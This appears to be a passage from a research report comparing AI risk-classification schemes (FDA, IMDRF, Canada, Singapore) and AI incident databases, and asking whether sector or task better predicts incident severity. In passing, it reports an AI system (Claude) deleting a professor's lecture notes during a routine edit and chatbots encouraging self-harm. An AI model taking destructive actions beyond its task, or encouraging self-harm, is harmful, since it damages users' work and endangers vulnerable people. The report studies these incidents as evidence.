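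### Decision support outside device regulation

American law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if the software meets four criteria. FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), interprets those criteria.

| Criterion | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Uses a radiologist's written report | Analyses the scan itself |
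| Uses medical information | Uses one blood glucose result | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Supports a health professional's decision | Lists treatment options in order of priority | Gives a definitive diagnosis, or advises the patient directly |
| Lets the professional review the basis | Identifies the studies behind the list | Raises an alarm for sepsis, which leaves too little time for review |

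The number of inputs can affect whether software counts as a device, because repeated measurements can form a "pattern", not because errors accumulate. A single glucose result is medical information, but software that analyses a pattern remains a device. Five successive intervals between heartbeats are enough to form a pattern. FDA acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements. For example, software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood panel can fall outside the device definition, but software that interprets hourly readings of pulse and blood oxygen cannot.

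The third criterion concerns the form of the output. A list of options, even in order of priority, can support a professional's judgement, but FDA regards a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction as replacing or directing that judgement. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, reports critics' objection that the 2022 guidance imposed conditions that weren't in the law.

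The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a corrected version on 29 January. Under the corrected version, software that gives a single specific output still fails the criterion. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

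Without this exception, developers would have an incentive to escape regulation by adding two poor options to one good one, which would lengthen the doctor's list without improving the choice. But applying the exception requires knowing that no other option is appropriate. If the software wrongly drops a suitable antibiotic, the doctor sees one recommendation, just as they would if no other antibiotic were suitable.

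A list of options doesn't guarantee that a doctor will exercise much independent judgment either. A doctor who always takes the first option gives the software as much influence as one who always follows a single recommendation. The FDA's test depends on what the software is intended to do, and a developer doesn't have to measure how often doctors depart from the list.

FDA considers time pressure under the fourth criterion. It reasons that a professional facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event can therefore benefit from the exception for single outputs, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Both predictions could use the same inputs and nearly the same calculation.

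The correction on 29 January removed a reference to time-critical decisions from the explanation of the third criterion. The change has little practical effect because software must meet all four criteria and urgent uses still fail the fourth.

Two of the guidance's examples show that documentation can determine whether a program is regulated as a device. One program ranks approved cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies, and another ranks approved depression treatments in much the same way. The first can fall outside device regulation because it gives doctors the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The second is a device because it does neither.

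The two cases are similar in field, form of output and time available, so neither a sector label nor the description "produces a ranking" would distinguish them. Better documentation should help doctors catch errors, but only if they read it. Explanations tend to reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier, and full study reports may not make it easier in a ten-minute consultation. FDA does recommend putting the most important information first and says that some developers may need to test usability.

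Under these criteria the hospital's triage ranker would be a device, because its users make urgent decisions. FDA says the same of a program that uses a radiologist's findings to decide whether a stroke patient should move to a specialist centre. Software can fall outside device regulation if it gathers aftercare instructions to help a nurse assemble discharge papers, but not if it gives treatment recommendations directly to patients.

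### Where the two medical schemes disagree

The FDA's guidance refers readers to the IMDRF matrix, but the two can rank systems differently. IMDRF places software that counts cells in images of body fluids in Category I. The FDA's guidance treats a similar program, which identifies patients with low white blood cell counts, as a device, partly because it analyses an image. IMDRF gives a higher category, II, to a program that estimates the risk of stroke or heart disease, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for a similar program.

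This isn't necessarily a mistake. The FDA's criteria determine whether software is regulated as a device, not how strictly, and the cell counter could still face fairly light requirements. But device status is a poor substitute for a severity score, because the type of input can decide it even when the likely harm is small.

IMDRF and FDA also disagree about whether a mealtime insulin calculator for people with diabetes is time-critical, though they describe it in almost the same words. IMDRF puts it in Category II and says that the treatment is not normally time-critical, whereas FDA says that the calculator supports time-critical decisions. They may mean different things by the term, since IMDRF applies it to the condition and FDA to the decision. Either way, a researcher who used "time-critical" as a task label would have to define it more precisely before comparing harms.

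### AI evidence in drug development

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft for drug companies, proposes a simpler matrix for AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company separately rates model influence, which is how much the AI's evidence contributes compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is the significance of the harm that could follow from a wrong decision. Model risk rises with either one. The matrix requires expert judgement, and the FDA does not present it as a multiplication of the two ratings.

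| Use | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a potentially fatal side effect | High, because only the model decides | High | High |
| Checking from images whether vials contain the right volume | Low, because staff also measure a sample from each batch | High | Medium |

The draft separates influence from stakes more cleanly than the IMDRF matrix does, because companies must rate the consequence without considering how they use the model. If a doctor also independently assessed each trial participant, the model's influence would fall, but wrongly sending someone home would be just as dangerous.

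Decision consequence covers probability as well as severity. In a footnote, FDA recommends considering both how severe the adverse outcome would be and how probable it is. A rare death and a common minor injury could therefore get the same rating, and anyone who wanted to test severity alone would have to separate it from probability.

The rating for the vials also depends on what kind of error the model makes. Suppose staff measure 20 vials from a large batch. If the model has missed a fault that underfilled every vial, the first measurement will reveal it. But if it has missed a problem that affects one vial in 200, the sample has only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.995^20) of including a bad vial. A "low influence" rating may therefore understate the model's influence when errors are scattered.

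High-risk models would need to meet stricter performance standards, and companies would have to tell the FDA more about them. For some low-risk models, the agency might ask for very little. The draft excludes AI that only improves efficiency, for example by helping to write a regulatory submission, as long as it doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Like the FDA's decision-support criteria, the draft has no separate factor for reversibility, although VITAL, the scoring formula for drug companies' agents, does.

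The draft was still not final in mid-2026 (Drug Discovery News, *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*). In July, the agency's drug centre added another AI document to its plans, on checking software used in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*).

### A possible matrix for generative AI devices

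On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper with 26 questions about regulating generative AI (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The paper suggests another classification with two axes. One runs from information that doesn't direct anyone to fully autonomous action, and the other from limited to severe harm (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). According to MedTech Dive, a program that only estimates someone's future cardiovascular risk would be at the low end of the first axis.

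The harm axis rates how much harm an incorrect output could cause. This is close to severity, meaning the harm done once a failure has happened. A classification of this kind would therefore be easier to test than one that mixes severity with likelihood.

Generative systems are hard to classify because one product may accept open-ended questions and perform many tasks. IMDRF assigns software with several uses to the highest category that its stated purpose covers. That rule would probably put a general medical chatbot's answers about opening hours in the same category as its answers about chest pain. Labelling each function separately would be more precise, but the manufacturer would have to stop users from drifting between functions.

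Functions that patients use directly may need stronger controls because patients are less able to recognise errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says its paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The FDA invited comments on the paper until 19 October 2026.

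### Canada's points system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions. Before using such a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the project, system, algorithm, decision, impact and data. Most answers carry points, and the total as a share of the maximum score determines which of four levels applies.

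| Level | Share of points | Typical impact | Some of the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The same, but with peer review |
| III | 51–75% | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | Peer review; a human makes the final decision; the head of the department approves the system |
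| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | Stricter peer review; a human makes the final decision; the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, approves the system |

The questionnaire has separate questions on whether the impacts can be reversed and how long they will last. But reversibility affects the score less than the level descriptions suggest, because the questions about it supply only a few of the available points. The directive describes Level II impacts as likely reversible, yet a system with irreversible effects could still reach only Level II if most of its other answers scored low. Adding up points works well when many small concerns matter together, but it can dilute one very serious concern.

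Mitigation can also lower the level. A second set of questions covers consultation and safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80% of those points gets a 15% deduction from its risk score. For example, the deduction would move a system for deciding benefit claims that scores 54% from Level III to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. The safeguards may well make failures less likely, but wide consultation beforehand doesn't help a claimant who loses their home after a wrongful refusal, and removing the human decision could let more wrongful refusals through.

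In one published assessment, Canada's immigration department placed its tool for sorting overseas visitor visa applications at Level II. The tool can automatically find routine applicants eligible, but only an officer can refuse an application. This puts human review where an error would hurt the applicant most directly. The tool can still affect applicants it doesn't approve, since an officer may look at their applications more sceptically.

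### Singapore's factors for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and has no points or levels. Organisations use it to decide which jobs are suitable for an agent and what limits to set.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI separates factors that affect the impact of a failure from those that affect its likelihood. The impact factors include the agent's field and use, its access to sensitive data and external systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether its actions are reversible. The likelihood factors include the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task.

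An agent that can only read a booking database can't delete it, so removing permission to make changes rules out one kind of severe failure. The agent could still expose private information, a risk that the insurance scheme for agents misses. Singapore lists access to sensitive data as a separate factor, so an organisation is less likely to overlook this risk.

Autonomy could affect either likelihood or severity. A clerk who stops an agent from sending a wrong payment prevents the failure, while a clerk who recovers the payment an hour after it was sent reduces the loss. Incident records would need to include when the human stepped in, or the same safeguard could appear to reduce likelihood in one case and severity in another.

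The framework assigns no weights to its factors, so two organisations could agree on every factor and still make different decisions about the same agent. This makes it useful for designing limits but hard to test as a predictor.

### Comparing the schemes

| Scheme | Inputs and aggregation | Form of output or action | Degree of influence | Reversibility | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDRF matrix | Aggregation usually counts as informing | Triage counts as driving care | One of two scales | Only through the patient's condition | Seriousness of the patient's situation |
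| FDA decision-support criteria | Images, signals and patterns | Options or a specific instruction | Whether a professional can review the basis | No separate factor | Mainly through time-critical uses |
| FDA drug-development draft | No separate factor | Excludes drafting that doesn't affect safety or results | Model influence | No separate factor | Decision consequence |
| Canada's assessment | Asks about the data and their sources | Asks what the system does | Asks whether it assists or replaces human judgement | Scored, along with duration | Rights, health, economic interests and the environment |
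| Singapore's framework | Access to sensitive data | Reading or changing data | Autonomy | A listed factor | Field and use |

All five schemes consider influence and stakes in some form, as does the US federal test for high-impact AI. Aggregation has the weakest role, although it can hide errors from the people meant to review the output. The medical schemes also show that stakes vary widely within a single sector, because health includes both migraine and stroke. Their second scale therefore describes the setting in more detail rather than the structure of the task.

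Three cells of the IMDRF matrix belong to Category II: treating a non-serious condition, driving care in a serious situation and informing care in a critical one. Researchers could check whether the category captures severity. If it does, failures in those three cells should do about equal harm on average, and failures in Category III should do more.

Recall counts alone couldn't settle this. Regulators may test high-category software more thoroughly before approval, which would reduce recalls, and watch it more closely afterwards, which would increase them. Recall counts also don't measure how badly patients were hurt. Researchers would need to start with confirmed failures, find out what happened to each patient, and have the harm scored by raters who didn't know the software's category.

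## What incident data show about sector, task and severity

Public databases now list thousands of AI incidents, and some databases rate each incident's severity. Researchers could use these data to test whether sector or task better predicts severity, but nobody appears to have published a direct comparison. The existing data would support only a rough comparison, because the databases record few properties of the task and even experts often disagree about severity.

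### The three main databases

The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms and near-harms. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors review it. In March 2026 the database had 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). By mid-November the database had reached incident number 1828.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has labelled some of these incidents by sector, by level of autonomy and by whether they meet its definition of AI harm. Two people label each incident independently. The sector counts in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* add up to 268, so most incidents lack these labels.

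The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to label incidents from the AI Incident Database rather than collecting its own. Its latest overview, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, gives the number as 1,600. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, explains that one request to a model summarises and classifies the incident, and a second rates its severity from the summary of harms alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. The tracker at first rated ten types of harm separately, such as physical injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy, and now rates 13.

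The OECD's monitor is much larger because it is almost fully automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models search a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. They look for incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could.

| | AI Incident Database | MIT AI Incident Tracker | OECD monitor |
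|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Submitted reports, mostly news | The AI Incident Database | News articles |
| Size | 1,366 incidents (March 2026) | 1,600 incidents (2026) | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) |
| Sector | For some incidents | Not among its main labels; "domain" means a type of hazard | Industry |
| Task or purpose | System's goal, for some incidents | Main purpose, such as deepfake video generation | Broad task, such as content generation, and business function |
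| Autonomy | Three levels, for some incidents | Not among its main labels | Levels similar to those in the OECD's classification framework |
| Severity | Whether the incident meets CSET's definition of harm, for some incidents | A rating for each type of harm | A rating by a language model |

None of the three has a published field for aggregation, reversibility or the number of inputs. The omission of reversibility is surprising, because OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists it as a dimension of harm. The OECD's task labels separate "content generation" from "organisation/recommenders", which is close to the distinction between generating and ranking. The autonomy fields record how the system was set up, which is only a rough guide to how much it influenced the decision.

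Many entries also have gaps. Of the 20 latest entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* on 10 November 2026, 16 had a task label and eight had an autonomy level. Some gaps are unavoidable, since one entry concerned Norwegian limits on data centres and another a forecast of job losses in Germany. Even a complete entry can leave out important facts. When Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes during a routine edit, the monitor labelled the system's tasks as chatbot support and content generation. Those labels don't show that the system could delete files, or that the professor later recovered the notes.

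The OECD generates an entry's labels when it first adds the incident, and attaches new articles for only four days. A severity rating therefore usually reflects the first few days of news coverage and is unlikely to show later recoveries or losses.

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a common set of fields that includes sector, the application's purpose and severity. Researchers could use those three fields to make at least a basic comparison across databases.

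### Generated media and the EU's risk tiers

The MIT tracker also sorts incidents by the EU AI Act's risk tiers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* is undated, but its figures work out to about 1,217 incidents, a total the AI Incident Database reached in late 2025. A later page was online in November 2026.

| EU tier | Late 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 3% | 5% |
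| High-risk | 35% | 26% |
| Neither | 62% | 69% |

The high-risk share probably fell because the tracker relabelled some old incidents, rather than because AI incidents changed that much in a year. In late 2025, 35% of 1,217 incidents, or about 426, were high-risk. If the later page covers the same 1,600 incidents as the overview, its 26% share is about 416. Without relabelling, almost none of the nearly 400 new incidents could have been high-risk. The researchers had announced in June 2026 that they would reclassify the whole database with a newer model and clearer instructions.

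Most incidents outside the two upper tiers seem to involve media generated to deceive. Systems that generate video, voice or images account for around half of all reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and the most common purpose is making deepfake videos. About half of all incidents were intentional. In the late 2025 data, the tracker attributed 35% of all incidents, and 57% of incidents from 2025, to malicious actors.

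The Act's list of high-risk uses misses 69% of incidents, but other rules in the Act cover some of those. The Act bans some practices outright, including generating intimate images without consent. It also requires providers to mark AI-generated media and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The tracker's "limited risk" tier consists of systems with transparency duties of this kind, so an incident in that tier isn't necessarily evidence of a gap in the law.

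High-risk duties would also do little to prevent much of this harm. In one recent incident, somebody altered a video to make a Slovenian surgeon appear to recommend a fake remedy for parasites. Testing the software for accuracy would not have helped, because it worked as its user intended, and neither would human oversight, because that user was the fraudster. Criminal law, action by the platform that carried the advertisement, and limits on the tool are more likely to help.

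The percentages also count every incident equally, regardless of severity. Suppose 69 scams outside the list cost their victims £100 each, while 31 failures of listed systems each led to somebody losing a job. The list would cover less than a third of the incidents but most of the harm. Most of the harm could also fall outside the list, since some deepfake frauds cost millions. Comparing the average severity in each tier would be more informative. The tracker's charts let users filter by both tier and severity, but the same models assign both labels from the same news reports.

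Those reports often lack the facts that determine the legal tier, such as the provider's intended purpose and whether the system performed only a minor task. The mix of incidents also depends on who collects them. In the tracker's late 2025 data, fraud and targeted manipulation made up about 27% of incidents. In *RiskNet* (2026), another dataset drawn from news, the share was 11.75%, and the largest category was lack of capability or robustness, at 19.78%.

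### How well experts agree on severity

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot study that tested the tracker's labels. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents. For each incident, they rated the severity of ten types of harm and chose an EU tier. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on joint answers, which the researchers used to judge eight language models.

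The study measured agreement with weighted kappa, which compares the gaps between two people's ratings with the gaps that would arise by chance:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The formula squares the gap between the two experts' ratings, so a three-level gap, such as 1 versus 4, counts nine times as much as a one-level gap.

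The experts' agreement scores were 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU tier, which are "fair" and "moderate" by a common rule of thumb. Their squared disagreement about severity was still 69% of what chance would produce.

The severity figure could be somewhat misleading, because kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases, if nearly all the cases have the same rating. That is probably common here, since an incident that invades someone's privacy, for example, usually causes no environmental damage. Ten incidents are also too few for a precise estimate. Changing one EU tier classification would shift exact agreement by ten percentage points.

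Several models agreed with the joint severity ratings at least as well as the two experts had agreed with each other, but the experts' agreement was low. The models had more difficulty with the EU tiers, where four of the eight did worse than chance with the original instructions. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on every set of labels. But the researchers had developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for others. They plan to set some incidents aside for a fairer test.

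Unreliable ratings make it much harder to compare sector with task. As a rough approximation, suppose that the disagreements are random and that a reliability of 0.31 means that 31% of the variation in one person's ratings reflects real differences in severity. If task truly explained 40% of the variation in severity and sector 30%, the data would show

- 0.40 × 0.31 = 12.4% for task
- 0.30 × 0.31 = 9.3% for sector

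A clear ten-point difference would shrink to about three points, which chance could easily hide or reverse in a small sample. Averaging several people's ratings would help. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k independent raters is

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With five raters it would be 0.69, and the difference between task and sector would be about seven points. Five language models might not help as much, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Asking one model repeatedly would help even less. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer to a repeated question 94% of the time, but it can be consistently wrong.

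Some errors will also bias the comparison toward one label. If a rater assumes that any incident in a hospital must be serious, sector will appear to predict severity because the rater used it to judge severity. Similarly, a rater who finds autonomous agents alarming would rate their incidents as more severe, making autonomy look like a good predictor.

The tracker rates each type of harm on a separate scale, and Mylius doesn't claim that a 3 for privacy is as bad as a 3 for physical injury. Using the highest rating for each incident, as some of the tracker's charts do, therefore treats equal ratings for different harms as equally severe. Since sectors tend to produce different types of harm, an apparent difference in severity between health and the media could just reflect how the scales were written.

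### The closest existing studies

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that researchers have used incident databases to study recurring types of harm, the gap between what developers expected and what went wrong, and how organisations responded. Several studies use some of the data needed to compare sector and task, but none of them makes the comparison.

CSET's charts give some idea of outcomes by sector. They show how many incidents in each sector met CSET's definition of AI harm, which requires a harmful event directly linked to an AI system's behaviour.

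| Sector | Labelled incidents | Met the definition of harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Transport and storage | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 72% |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| Education | 15 | 6 | 40% |

These large differences are based on few incidents. If three more health incidents had met the definition, the sector's share would have risen from 47% to 67%. The definition also doesn't measure severity. A death and a minor injury can both meet it, and an incident with serious consequences can fail to meet it if the link to the AI system is unclear.

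The most detailed work on tasks is *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, by De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026). They used GPT-5 to identify 286 workplace incidents among 1,256 from the AI Incident Database. They then matched 214 of these to 93 tasks, such as gathering legal research, from a standard American list of what people do in each occupation. The tasks covered 12 sectors.

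The researchers also surveyed 202 workers about the traits they would want in an AI system for tasks they knew well, using 12 pairs of opposites such as imaginative or practical. The researchers then used GPT-5 to judge whether the system in each incident had shown the opposite of the trait workers preferred, and whether the incident would have happened without that mismatch. By this measure, mismatched traits caused 179 of the 214 incidents, or 83.6%.

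That figure is less striking than it sounds. The most common mismatch, found in 58.8% of the mismatched cases, was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one. Most errors could probably be described as a lack of precision, so this mismatch partly just means that something went wrong. The study also didn't compare these systems with others that had the same traits but caused no incident.

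The differences between sectors are more useful. In legal work the typical problem was an imaginative system that invented sources, while in human resources it was a fast system that didn't explain its decisions. This suggests that the form of a failure varies by sector, but the reason may be that lawyers mostly use AI to write and human resources departments mostly use it to assess people. The study can't separate the two explanations because its instructions allowed a match only if both the task and the sector fitted the incident.

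The study did show that people can label tasks fairly reliably. Two researchers checked GPT-5's choice of tasks and agreed with each other at an unweighted kappa of 0.89. That isn't directly comparable with the 0.31 for severity, because checking a suggested answer is easier than rating an incident from scratch. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues studied the incidents' causes, not their severity. But their incidents come from the same database as the MIT tracker's, so a researcher could combine the task labels with the severity ratings. The 482 matches are spread over 93 tasks, though, an average of only about five each.

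The tracker's ratings can also be misleading when researchers use them for the wrong purpose. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied methods for tracking diseases to 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles. It found that 33 were "negligible", 39 "minor", three "substantial" and none "severe", so 96% fell in the two lowest levels.

But two well-known fatal crashes, involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, were in the lowest two levels. Abraham and colleagues used a field that measures impact on national security, which they acknowledge is a poor proxy for physical harm. The 96% therefore doesn't show that autonomous vehicle incidents are mostly mild, and it doesn't apply to AI incidents in general.

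Abraham and colleagues gave each negligible incident a weight of 1, each minor one 3, each substantial one 10 and each severe one 50. The 75 incidents add up to 180 points. Correcting the ratings of the two fatal crashes to "severe" would raise the total to at least 274, an increase of more than half.

In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the tracker. For each of the ten types of harm, they counted how many incidents had each severity rating from 1 to 5, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. They then measured how unevenly the incidents were spread across the ratings, using a version of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality.

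Environmental harm had the highest score, at 0.461, and malicious content the lowest, at 0.359. Environmental harm scored highest because nearly all incidents received the lowest rating for it. The index would be about 0.462 if every incident had the same rating, even the lowest, so a high score does not mean that a harm is severe.

The same study also uses a simpler measure of how far the ratings lean towards the severe end. For direct harm, this measure ranks malicious content first and environmental harm last, and the full ranking is the reverse of the first one, apart from one swapped pair. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high score on their main index doesn't mean greater severity. They compared types of harm rather than sectors or tasks, so their results don't favour either as a way to classify risk.

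*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) presents a scoring scheme developed from more than 1,200 incidents. It sorts the ways AI systems fail into 29 groups, such as problems with inputs or with the model's behaviour. The scheme scores each group by multiplying likelihood by impact, then adjusts the score for context, applicable rules, technical weaknesses, place of deployment and any remaining risk. A final layer uses simulations to estimate how much the score could vary.

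CORTEX can help an organisation decide which problems to fix first, but it can't show whether sector or task predicts severity, because its score includes likelihood and already gives weight to both sector and task.

The meta-analysis of automation experiments remains closer to a real test of a task property than any of these studies.

### How to test the two labels

A proper test would measure how well sector and task each predict the severity of incidents that the researcher has not yet seen. One group of people would label every incident by sector and task, and a different group would rate its severity, without seeing the labels where possible. The researcher would then use the older incidents to predict the severity of newer ones from sector alone, from task alone and from both, and compare the predictions with the actual ratings.

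The following figures are invented. Suppose the older incidents include equal numbers from each of four groups, with these average severities on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Invented averages | Ranking | Drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 4 | 2 |
| Employment | 3 | 1 |

If we knew only the sector of a new incident, we would predict a severity of 3 for health (the average of 4 and 2) and 2 for employment. If we knew only the task, we would predict 3.5 for ranking and 1.5 for drafting. If we knew both, we would use the figure in the table.

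Now suppose four new incidents occur, also invented:

| New incident | Actual severity | Predicted from sector | Predicted from task | Predicted from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, ranking | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Health, drafting | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Employment, ranking | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Employment, drafting | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Average squared error | | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In this example, the prediction error is 1.50 with the sector alone, 0.75 with the task alone, and 0.50 with both. Both labels improve the prediction, but the task improves it more.

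The conclusion depends heavily on the first incident. If its severity were 3 rather than 5, the error would be 0.25 for task alone and 0.50 for each of the other two, so adding the sector to the task would make the predictions worse. A rating error of that size is quite possible, because Mylius's spot checks suggested that around 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A real test would need hundreds of incidents and a measure of how much the results could vary by chance.

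Checking the predictions on new incidents matters because a detailed set of labels can fit past incidents by chance. Twenty sectors and seven tasks make 140 combinations. Spread evenly, the tracker's 1,600 incidents would provide about 11 for each, but many combinations would have none. A researcher could instead estimate one effect for each sector and one for each task, which takes only 26 numbers. This method assumes that ranking adds the same amount of severity in every sector, so it could miss an unusually dangerous combination, such as emergency triage.

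Related incidents should also stay in the same group, either old or new. If ten reports concern the same faulty hiring system and nine are among the old incidents, predicting the tenth is too easy.

### Why the available incidents could mislead

Even a well-designed test can give the wrong answer if the incidents it uses aren't typical. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that databases based on news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms. For example, news outlets report a fatal crash the day it happens but may never report a ranking system that slightly reduces some people's chances of getting a job.

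Uneven reporting could make ranking failures look more severe than they are. Suppose that one in ten failures is severe for both ranking and generating tasks, and that journalists report half the severe failures of each kind. Suppose they also report 10% of the mild generating failures, because anyone can see a silly picture or a false sentence, but only 1% of the mild ranking failures.

| Invented figures, per 1,000 failures | Severe and reported | Mild and reported | Severe share of reports |
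|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| Generating | 50 | 90 | 36% |

In a database built from these reports, ranking failures would look more than twice as likely to be severe, although there is no real difference. Adding more incidents from the same newspapers would not correct this bias. If severe ranking failures were the ones that nobody noticed, the database could instead make ranking failures look less likely to be severe than they are.

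Editors' choices also affect the mix. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, some of them through deliberate searches of older news (Atherton, 2026). These searches produced clusters of incidents from Kosovo and incidents involving autonomous vehicles. Journalists' interests change too. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted incidents into 14 themes and found that coverage of some was growing, while coverage of others came and went or declined.

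An incident isn't a consistent unit of harm. The AI Incident Database's entries in November 2026 included a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly took at least US$28 million from more than 20,000 people and a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone, each counted as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two incidents for 2024, with one case in each, and 12 for 2025, which together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

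The databases also lack figures for exposure, which are needed to estimate likelihood but not to study severity. Image and voice generators may dominate the databases because they are especially prone to misuse, because people use them so much, or because the results attract attention.

Autonomous vehicles are a rare case with better data. Companies that test them in California must report collisions within ten days and state how far their vehicles have driven. When Abraham and colleagues compared these official reports with the AI Incident Database, the monthly numbers had a correlation of only 0.12. Cruise suspended its service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Average monthly incidents in the database rose over the next six months as the media covered the story, while Cruise's officially reported collisions fell almost to zero.

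From December 2020 to November 2024, there were 39 incidents in the database and 23.4 million autonomous miles, or about 1.7 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall, although the decline could be due to chance. The rate is approximate because some of the incidents happened outside California.

Overlap between sector and task is harder to fix. Nearly all recorded failures in transport involve systems that steer vehicles, and most of the well-known ones in law involve generated text. If 98 of 100 legal incidents involve drafting, the other two provide almost all the evidence about how task matters within law. When the overlap is complete, sector and task lead to the same predictions, so no statistical method can separate their effects.

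Researchers could look for failures in the missing combinations of sector and task, such as failures of systems that rank legal documents or draft messages to passengers. They could take similar numbers from each combination, even if some are much rarer in practice, because the test compares severity rather than frequency. They would probably have to find these failures in complaints, audits and companies' own records instead of the news.

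New reporting laws will help less than they might. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but does not require authorities to combine or publish them. The laws in California and New York cover only a few developers and the most serious events. Reports on high-risk systems will leave out most uses that the EU Act doesn't list as high-risk, so they can't show whether failures in those uses are just as harmful. Mild failures, which a study of severity needs for comparison, will also be missing because companies need to report only serious incidents.

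## How each kind of label works as a legal rule

A label that predicts severity well can still make a poor legal rule, because companies have to apply it to their own products and often save money by getting it wrong. In a hypothetical market, suppose 100 systems could do severe harm. If companies applied the labels correctly, a task label would identify 90 of them and a sector label 70. If companies misapply the task label to a third of the 90, by mistake or on purpose, the task rule covers only 60 systems. If they misapply the sector label to one in twenty of the 70, the sector rule still covers about 67, which makes it the better rule here even though the sector label is the weaker predictor.

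### Four tests for a label

| | Sector label | Task label |
|---|---|---|
| Can a provider apply it before release? | Yes, if the product is for one field | Usually for ranking or generating; rarely for influence or reversibility |
| Can an authority check it? | Mostly, from advertisements, contracts and customers | Partly, by running the product; influence requires watching its users |
| Can a provider game it? | Yes, by describing the product as general business software | Yes, by renaming a score, splitting up the system or adding a token reviewer |
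| Does it stay true? | Until a customer uses the product in another field | Until an update, a new setting or a change in users' habits |

Degree of influence does worst on these tests, although nearly every official scheme relies on it. It differed widely between the two hiring experiments, so a provider can't predict it for an unfamiliar customer.

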